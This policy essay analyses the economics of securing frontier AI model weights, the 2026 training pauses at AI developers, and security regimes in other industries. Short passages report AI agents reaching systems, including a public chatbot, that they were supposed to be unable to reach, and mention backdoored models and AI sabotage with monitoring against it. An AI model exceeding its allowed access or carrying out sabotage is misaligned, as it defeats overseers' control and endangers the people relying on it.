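The problem is worse in computer networks, because an intruder who gets into one machine can often move on to all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities, an owner whose nine neighbours on the network had no protection would pay at most about 77 for a defence that would be worth 200 to it in isolation. The most it would pay falls towards zero as the network grows.

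Frontier developers use many of the same cloud providers and software libraries, and they hold similar models. A thief who wants a frontier model needs only one, and will probably look for the developer with the weakest defences. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, two with a 2% risk of theft and the third with 20%. If the risks are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least one model is about 23%. If one of the safer developers spent the extra $2 billion from the earlier example, the chance would fall to 22%. If the third developer cut its risk to 2% instead, the chance would fall to 6%. The money would therefore do the most good at the third developer, where a competitor least wants to spend it.

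In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish saw this as an argument for centralisation. He expected some companies to remain relatively weakly secured even if all of them had to reach SL5, and fewer companies would mean fewer places to attack. He was also quite worried about a government gaining exclusive control of such a technology, and had no detailed plan for avoiding that.

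When each company would invest if the others did, a small incentive can be enough to get them all to invest. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest is also the cheapest to recruit. In the paper's airline example, a fine or subsidy of just over 5 makes screening worthwhile for an airline whatever the other airline does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a committed group of leaders cannot get the rest to invest, because each of the others still gains by not investing.

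Another option is to make the careless company pay for the damage it causes. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that an airline liable for harm to the other airline would screen whenever screening cost less than 300. But investigators took many months to establish which bag had destroyed the Pan Am flight and where it came from. Harm from a stolen model leaves less evidence. It might occur years later in another country, and the victims would have to prove which copy of which model had caused it. Lawsuits could still cover clearer cases, such as a breach that exposes customers' data.

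### What rivals gain while one company pays

Neither of these accounts includes competition for customers. To add it, let b be the benefit to a developer of its own security and c the cost. Let e be what it gains from a rival's security, for instance because thieves then have no comparable model to use against everyone. Let d be the business a developer loses if it pays for security and its rival does not. A developer will invest if b ≥ c + d. If the lost business goes to the rival, this condition applies whatever the rival does, because a developer that does not invest while its rival does gains d. Both gain from investing together if b + e > c.

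With another set of invented numbers, b = 3, e = 2, c = 4 and d = 2, a developer that invests is 3 units worse off, so neither invests. Yet if both invested, each would gain 1 unit. Kunreuther and Heal's example of expensive airline screening has the same structure, with each airline receiving a benefit of 200 from its own screening and 80 from the other airline's.

A government could help by paying for shared tools that reduce c to 2.5, or by imposing a common rule under which nobody can launch a model sooner by skipping the protection, which would remove d.

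| Situation | Gain from investing, whatever the rival does (b − c − d) | Gain to each if both invest (b + e − c) |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | −3 | 1 |
| Shared tools only | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Common rule only | −1 | 1 |
| Shared tools and common rule | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With shared tools alone, each developer still fears falling behind. With the rule alone, both developers would gain if both complied fully, but each would still save 1 unit by doing less than the rule requires. The government would have to inspect closely and impose penalties that outweigh that saving, but security is hard to inspect. With both the tools and the rule, each developer has its own reasons to do the work properly.

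The effect of shared tools depends on whether a rival gains when a developer that pays for security alone falls behind. If the rival gains nothing, cheaper tools make investment worthwhile for each developer as long as the other invests too. The developers are then in the same position as the airlines with affordable screening, and a credible promise to invest together might be enough. But when developers compete closely for the same customers, the rival seems likely to gain.

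Foreign rivals make d harder to remove because a national rule does not bind them. If 0.8 of the 2 units went to companies abroad, investing would leave a developer 0.3 units worse off, even with the shared tools and the rule. Investing would leave the developer worse off whenever more than 0.5 units went abroad. The government could respond by making the tools cheaper (in this example, a cost of 2.2 would be enough) or by persuading other countries to adopt a similar rule.

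But a foreign rival can also be the likely thief, or work closely with a state that is. Losing its model to such a rival weakens a developer's competitive position, so foreign competition raises b as well as d. Which effect is larger depends on the protection. One that slows research every day is certain to weaken that position, while a theft may never happen.

That difference also affects which tools are worth building. The price of a security tool matters little to a company that spends billions on computing. A month's delay, or a rule that stops researchers from talking to each other, matters much more. Shared tools that spare researchers such delays and restrictions would reduce d along with c, and would be worth more than one would guess from their price.

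Rivalry and harm to others both contribute to the shortfall. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two forces for a related problem, the speed of research. In its model, three developers compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe, and each counts only a third of the danger that its haste creates. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

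Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe if that probability is 75% at full speed, and 44% if it is 25%. These shares are averages because the result depends on which force is removed first. Gan assumed the speed of the race and then chose the strength of the competition to fit it. The model also holds safety effort fixed. It therefore cannot give a value for d in security, but it suggests that a policy such as liability, which targets only externalities, would leave much of the problem in place.

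### Rich companies that already guard their property

Frontier developers can afford good security and have a strong incentive to protect the source of their income. Ladish thought existing incentives might be enough for SL3, and perhaps SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5. Competition can also encourage caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on frontier AI, argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety. Tsoy found that businesses that build on someone else's model and compete with each other generally invest more than would maximise their industry's profit.

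Wealth does not appear in Gordon and Loeb's formula, though. A developer with ten times as much cash but the same amount to lose would still stop at $900 million. Growth matters because a more valuable company has more to lose. If the private loss rose fourfold to $200 billion, the developer would spend $1.9 billion and reduce its risk to 1%, even without a programme. But if the harm to outsiders also rose fourfold, the best amount for everyone would be $5.9 billion. Developers would spend more on security as they grew, but their spending would fall short by the same proportion.

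The article on insurance adds that developers might benefit from safety in the long run but are bound by the short-term demands of the race. It describes them as rational companies that believe the winner will more or less decide humanity's fate. Such a company has a strong reason to guard its models against the competitor it fears, since it might lose the race if that competitor stole them. But a developer that mainly watches a nearby rival may worry less about a foreign intelligence service than about releasing its next model a month late.

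The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also think the market falls short. More than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research ranked public-private partnerships sixth among the most important priorities. One stated aim is public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking records informed opinion, but settling the matter would require data on how much developers spend and which protections they have turned down for lack of a business case.

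Still, the objection should influence what a programme pays for. If companies would reach SL3 without help, a subsidy for SL3 mostly replaces money they would have spent anyway. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of fire protection by Orszag and Stiglitz, who noted that people tend to invest less in security when the government invests more. Public money adds most at the security levels that a developer would not fund on its own.

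### Stolen models that soon go out of date

Another objection is that model weights are not worth so much protection, because they lose their value quickly. On this view, developers who publish their weights are only months behind the leaders, so an attacker who steals weights gains only a short advantage. The attacker may not need to steal them at all, because adversarial distillation can reproduce many of the model's abilities.

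If rapid ageing reduced all the losses from a theft in the earlier example by three-quarters, the developer would spend $400 million and the right amount would be $1.4 billion. Both figures fall by more than half, but the developer still spends less than a third of what it should. Rapid ageing would therefore justify a smaller programme, but it would remove the need for one only if the harm to outsiders shrank much faster than the harm to the company.

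If criminals could download an equally capable model six months later, a theft gives them only a six-month lead. That might limit the harm from some kinds of misuse, but six months is a long time at the present pace. If task horizons double every four months, a model half a year ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long. Defenders could use the same six months to repair the flaws that such a model would find. An intruder who keeps his access can also stay up to date by taking each new model as it appears.

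Unreleased models are also more exposed to theft than to copying, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. Published alternatives are further behind an unreleased model than behind any model on sale. A thief would therefore gain most from stealing a model in the months before the public hears of it.

A developer can also be a target for sabotage without having anything that others lack. Nevo's wartime backdoor becomes more valuable to an adversary as more businesses and public agencies adopt the model, even if many similar models are available. Like Thiergart's warning about sabotage, this is based on argument, not on a known case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could erase a substantial part of a developer's lead, although it is uncertain which methods states would be willing to use. One possible method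 is stealing algorithmic insights.

The objection is strongest for a model that has been on sale for some time and has close published equivalents. SL5 protection for its weights would be hard to justify, and monitoring for customers who collect answers in bulk might achieve more. A programme designed with this in mind would put its most expensive protections around unreleased models and the systems that train them.

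## What happens when one developer slows down for security

Researchers use the systems that train unreleased models every day, so protecting those systems slows their work. A developer that accepts this delay alone risks falling behind, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI still held back new models to work on safety and security, without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

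### Where security costs research time

On an isolated network, someone has to check each software library or dataset and carry it across before a researcher can use it, so one missing component can hold up an experiment. Restricted access to weights mostly affects people who study or modify a model's internals. They have to work through an interface that permits only certain operations, and wait for an engineer to add any others they need. Approvals add further delays. Vetting delays when recruits can start useful work, and strict rules shrink the pool of people a developer can hire.

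Much of the evidence on how far security measures slow a developer down is opinion. Thiergart gives no number to support the view that government-style compartments would reduce productivity prohibitively, and the experts consulted on algorithmic insights disagree without giving numbers either. Anthropic has given figures for the time and staff needed to put new protections in place, which is a slightly different measure. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. It reassigned "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and was moving over 100 more. Part of the work was a set of highly restricted computing clusters that make its model designs harder to steal. Anthropic has not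 separated the time it needed for security from the time it needed for alignment.

Security rules that slowed a developer's research by 11.5% all year would set it back about six weeks. The same rules would cause a larger percentage slowdown as AI speeds up the rest of the work. A one-day approval adds 10% to an experiment lasting ten working days, but 50% if agents cut the experiment to two days. Developers can automate some of the checking, but people cannot review requests much faster than they do now.

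### What Anthropic will do without its rivals

In December 2025 METR found that eight of the 12 published safety policies included conditions for halting development, and nine included conditions for halting a release. Developers write these policies and can rewrite them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic decided that the security standard for the third of its "AI Safety Levels" (ASL-3) did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. This made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model.

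Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now separates the plans the company expects to carry out regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

| What AI models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
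|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them | Make a strong case that small teams cannot use the product or stolen weights to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make new and far worse weapons | Extend safeguards at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on likely threats | Probably security at about SL4 |
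| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that the models will not do so, using compartments, code review and monitoring as needed |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Probably security at about SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

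Anthropic's own column contains no RAND level. In the last row, Anthropic promises to research defences against the best-resourced attackers, but not to have them working by the time a model requires them. Its log of policy changes shows that it had launched those research projects by April 2026. Google DeepMind, in its policy, also treats SL4 as something the whole field must adopt together. Two leading developers are therefore unwilling to commit to SL4 on their own, which makes it a natural starting point for a shared programme.

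Under the February policy, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and the delay would last only as long as Anthropic believed it had a significant lead. The second is if its own protections were weaker than those of all competitors with such models, and it had strong evidence that those competitors could show they had contained the risk of catastrophe. If a single competitor adopted a better protection at reasonable cost, Anthropic would try to match it but would not necessarily delay.

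Neither condition for delay is likely to hold often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it makes its own safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the rivalry described in the previous section. But Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it gave up a firm promise because of a forecast. A firm promise also gives a company's security team a deadline that other departments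 have to respect. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap meant to create similar pressure, but says the goals in it are not hard commitments.

For the recommendations in the last column, Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Where governments do this through regulation, it wants countries to harmonise their rules. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could do some of the work voluntarily. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

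### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it first deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved. In August it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September. About a week later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. This suggests that the August pause had not driven many customers away.

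In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, but News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) does not quantify it.

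Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October Amodei wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on the company. Anthropic then delayed pretraining. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on more capable ones. Its customers still had recent products, because it had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

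If the leading American developers are three months apart, a six-week delay is about half of that gap. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By that measure, the delay set progress back as much as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

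The commercial effect is much harder to see. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes. Revenue growth had slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes mainly to unpopular models and competition from Astra. That quarter also ended before November, when pretraining was due to start. Amodei called the delays "costly", and NDTV reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A late start to pretraining would affect sales only months later, when the finished model would otherwise have gone on sale.

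Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the essay concludes that the company probably did reschedule something. Rivals deciding whether to slow down as well would want better evidence.

### Delay from missing security

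Missing protections can slow a developer down, though discussions of security and speed often assume otherwise. If Anthropic's restricted clusters had been ready in November, it could have spent the weeks of its delay on alignment alone and perhaps started training sooner. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its best models while it improved its safeguards, because its agents had reached places they were supposed to be unable to reach.

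Governments can impose delays too. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in summer 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Those restrictions were based on what the models could do, so better protection of the weights might not have prevented them, but it would have given the companies a stronger case for an earlier release.

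A developer can compare the time a protection costs with the time it might save. Let f be the fraction of research time that the protection takes up, T the length in weeks of a stoppage that it would prevent, and p the chance of such a stoppage in a given year. The protection saves time on average if

p × T > 52 × f

For a six-week stoppage, a protection that slows research by 2% uses up about one week a year and breaks even if p is 17%. That seems plausible, since two leading developers stopped work on new models in the same year. A protection that slows research by 10% would break even only if p were 87%. Well-designed access controls and monitoring may therefore save at least as much time as they use. Strict compartments between research teams probably do not, so they have to be justified by the harm that a theft would cause.

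### Three ways to avoid falling behind

Preparing protections in advance, which the SL5 Task Force calls optionality, means a developer does not have to wait for them to be built. Once the developer switches a protection on, however, it bears the running cost and can still lose ground to rivals that leave theirs off.

If all developers adopt the same protection on the same date, none of them gains by skipping it. But a common date does not make the protection easier to build. If it is not ready when their models are, the developers must either all wait or all proceed without it.

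Slowing the whole field gives developers time to build security measures that none of them has ready. It also requires the widest agreement, because a single developer that doesn't slow down can take customers from all the others. Until 2026, few leading figures in the industry had publicly called for this.

### Proposals for pacing the whole field

That changed in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They say the world may need to buy time for purposes that include developing security measures. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the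 signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of one, with a third party to support it. One signatory commented that the plan works only if it is international, and that implementing it badly could make things worse.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes three proposals. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes mandatory testing and a limit on how quickly developers may use new models to build their successors. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the required wait could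 be 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14. The government could also block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

OpenAI's proposals are less specific about the law but more specific about measurement. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify the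 first limit or when it would take effect. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea, arguing that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. They did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the N pieces that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

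perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity score of 8. Better models score lower, so a limit would set a minimum score. Scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into pieces. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that comparisons between laboratories are difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

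A perplexity limit also need not involve security. OpenAI wants the conditions for crossing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour. A developer might meet those conditions even if the model's weights were easy to steal, unless the agreement also required a particular level of protection. Amodei's outline is better in this respect because it makes security a condition for going further.

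All these proposals depend on inspection. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a training run had stopped, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to hide intellectual property. Evaluators with broad access are also a security risk, so a programme would have to vet them and decide which compartments they could enter.

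Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need a collective slowdown. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The 2026 pauses support him to some extent, because several companies stopped without a common rule. But each chose the length of its own pause, and a company weighing its own losses has little reason to wait long enough to protect everyone else.

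President Trump has also opposed broad restrictions on AI development. The White House accord he signed with six technology companies in September relies on them to police themselves. The Straits Times expects a possible clash over regulation with the new Congress, after Democratic gains in the midterm elections. Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

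### How much slowing a shared programme can avoid

A shared programme that started early enough could avoid much of the wait for protections that engineers already know how to build. For example, if a programme had developed and tested a common design for restricted clusters a year earlier, Anthropic would probably have needed fewer weeks and fewer reassigned staff in late 2026. For measures with lead times of two or three years, a programme that starts now will finish too late for the next few models. Until it finishes, developers can only share the delay or accept the risk.

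The programme could reduce the daily delays caused by approvals and restricted access, but not eliminate them. Better tools might cut a slowdown from 10% to 3%, and a common rule would slow competitors by the same 3%. Protections might also be slightly less demanding if developers adopted them together. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers within a credible industry-wide regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves of their weights, though they would still have to defend against states outside it.

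Those states also limit how long developers can delay together. Amodei estimates that American developers rarely lead major Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay by every American developer would leave their order relative to one another unchanged but use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size. If China joined the delay, or if the delay prevented a model theft that would have erased the lead, the American developers could wait longer.

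## How other high-risk industries raised their security

Like AI developers, companies in other industries have worried about paying for security while their rivals do not. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares eight American compliance regimes in which a regulator or an industry body sets common requirements. On the electric grid and in card payments, one careless company can endanger all the others. At nuclear and chemical plants, much of the harm from an attack would fall on people living nearby. In the remaining cases, the government wanted companies to protect sensitive data belonging to the government or to patients.

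Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the companies' defences work. They also warn that some features of the regimes are political compromises. The histories are more useful for showing how regimes fail, because auditors have documented many failures. The table combines the two regimes for government contractors and adds a British one for banks.

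| Regime | What prompted it | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Cost of non-compliance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Danger of a radiation release; stricter after September 2001 | Federal regulator | Regulator's inspectors, with mock attacks | Fines, loss of licence | Apparent industry influence on the assumed threat |
| Electric grid | Blackouts in 1965 and 2003 | Industry body, with federal approval | Industry body and federal regulator | Fines | Some companies ignored voluntary rules |
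| Chemical plants | Danger of theft or sabotage near homes | Federal government | Federal inspectors | Fines, until 2023 | Outdated guidance, then no legal authority |
| Government contractors | Sensitive data on private systems | Federal government | Government; for some rules, at first the contractors themselves | Loss of contracts | Contractors lacked basic protections |
| Payment cards | Widespread fraud | Industry council | Outside assessors and automatic scans | Penalties under contract | Scans missed known flaws |
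| Health records | Theft of records; move to digital files | Federal government | Federal auditors and investigators | Fines, publicity, sometimes prison | Too few investigators |
| Federal cloud services | Government data on private servers | Federal government | Outside assessors and automatic scans | Loss of authorisation | Slow approvals |
| British banks | Danger of attacks on the financial system | Central bank and other regulators | Private testers | Pressure from supervisors | Outsiders cannot compare banks |

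### Nuclear power and the attack each plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial nuclear plant in the United States and can suspend or revoke a licence. Its security rules are based on a "design basis threat", which specifies the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. RAND's attacker classes serve a similar purpose for AI, but a developer can stay in business without showing that it can stop any of them.

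The number of attackers a nuclear plant has to expect is secret, and it has a large effect on cost because a higher number generally means more guards, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security on the 15th Anniversary of 9/11* explains. Nearly 20 hijackers in four teams carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the NRC reportedly raised its number afterwards. Al-Qaeda had considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, decided against it partly because it wrongly believed that air defences protected the plant.

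The NRC revised the threat that nuclear plants must defend against in April 2003. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), credits the plants with upgrading their security but criticises the NRC's process for revising the threat. The final number of attackers generally matched what the agency's threat analysts had recommended, but other parts of the threat did not. NRC staff had changed some recommendations after the industry objected, for instance to the inclusion of certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO found that the process made the threat appear to be based on what companies considered feasible to defend against, though it did not conclude that the industry had dictated the changes.

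According to the Congressional Research Service's (2006) summary of findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no reviewable criteria for accepting or rejecting its analysts' advice, so outsiders could not check its decisions. GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, so that the analysts could assess the threat without pressure from industry. The NRC moved that task to other branches.

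Each plant must also face a mock attack every three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes the procedure. Inspectors first walk around the site, study the guards' positions and play through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weaknesses, with help from active-duty special forces. A mock force tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One team of guards fights the mock force with simulated weapons while another continues to protect the plant.

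The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. Before September 2001 each plant faced one every eight years, and in 2005 Congress wrote the three-year interval into law. In 2025 the defenders succeeded in 30 of 33 exercises, performed marginally in one and failed in two. Since 2018 they have failed between zero and two exercises a year. Each failure led to a finding of "very low" significance, which requires no further action from the regulator once the plant has corrected the problem. That grade is surprisingly mild for a failed defence, but outsiders cannot check it because the NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers.

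Companies that run nuclear power plants have decades of experience guarding dangerous sites, but in 2025 they had much more trouble meeting the rules for digital security than for physical security. Inspectors completed 26 cybersecurity reviews at the plants and recorded 41 findings, or about 1.6 per review. The other 259 reviews, on subjects such as guards, access and drug testing, produced 20 findings, or about one in every 13 reviews. Almost all the findings were minor. The NRC began this type of cybersecurity inspection only in 2022, so it expects the number of digital findings to fall as the plants gain experience.

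The best-known cost figures come from the nuclear industry, which was defending its record at the time. NEI Nuclear Notes (2008), a blog by the industry's trade association, reported more than $2 billion of extra security spending at 65 sites since 2001, about $31 million per site, and over 60% more guards. Walters, writing for the same association two years later, put the increase at around 5,000 officers. The American Action Forum, a think tank, quotes an estimate of 9,000 security staff at 61 plants, almost 150 each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected one of its later rules to cost all the plants together a one-time $116 million or so and about $39 million a year, in addition to the cost of earlier orders.

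The NRC is now relaxing some of these requirements. In April 2026 its commissioners voted to let plants run the mock attacks themselves after 2028, with NRC staff observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commissioners also dropped labels such as "effective" and "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that plants know their buildings best and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win. The NRC will still choose the target, and it says it keeps the power to review and approve scenarios (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

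In Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. He thinks the change will make it harder to meet Congress's requirements on conflicts of interest. The NRC replied that such conflicts matter much less when an exercise is for training and nobody passes or fails. The plants' record of defeating nearly every mock attack is an argument for lighter supervision, but the regulator designed and graded those tests. If defences decline after 2028, there will be no comparable results to show it.

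The same vote cut routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Cybersecurity inspections will happen every three years instead of every two, although they produce the most findings. In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed physical-security rules with broader performance criteria. Together with changes to drug testing and other rules, this would save the industry and the agency about $45 million to $52 million a year. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an agency statement that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the proposal a way to save plant owners money.

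### The nuclear industry's own reviewers

Nuclear companies also review one another. In 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO gives the results to the company's leaders but does not publish them. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the company money.

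INPO deals mainly with safe operation, so its history is only indirect evidence about security. Its members also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Many of the companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. They also knew that the NRC could close a plant that ignored its problems. Secrecy probably helps staff speak frankly to reviewers, but it means the public has to trust the industry's account of itself.

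### The electric grid, from voluntary to binding rules

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Electricity companies responded by creating the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary rules for keeping the grid running. The companies depend on one another for power at times of high demand, so a failure at one can spread to the rest. Even so, some companies did not fully follow the rules, and NERC had no legal power to enforce them.

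NERC itself asked Congress for that power. Congress granted it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Binding rules came 40 years after the first blackout, and only after a second. The causes of the 2003 blackout included overgrown trees and a software fault that disabled a control room's alarms, and neither blackout was an attack. The digital and physical security standards that followed therefore rest on a law that Congress passed largely to prevent accidents.

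NERC still writes the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve them and can enforce them. Engineers who know the grid can therefore draft rules that work, and companies have to follow them. The voluntary period was a poor substitute for enforcement, but it made enforcement easier to introduce because by 2005 NERC had decades of experience writing rules, which a new government agency would have lacked.

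Letting industry draft the rules may have made them less demanding. Mitch and colleagues report that in 2019 GAO found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. They give no figures on whether binding rules reduced successful intrusions, so the history shows more clearly that legal power improves compliance than how much that compliance improves security.

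### Chemical plants and the law that expired

More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility, according to Mitch and colleagues. The federal programme for these sites was preventive. It covered facilities that held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals and gave them 18 performance standards to meet, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computers. Each facility assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a security plan, and government inspectors then judged whether it was good enough.

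Facilities in the chemical programme were free to choose their own security methods. A rule that every site must have a perimeter fence makes sense for an isolated factory but not for a university laboratory on an open campus, where locks and access checks on one building would do more. This freedom also makes inspection harder, because two inspectors may disagree about whether a plan is adequate. A small company may not have anyone who can write a good plan. Inspectors often worked with facilities on their plans, which helped less experienced owners but took up staff time.

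Broad standards that don't prescribe any particular technology can still become outdated in practice if the guidance for interpreting them isn't updated. Facilities relied on such guidance, and in 2020 GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Some facilities told reviewers that the guidance no longer applied to their systems.

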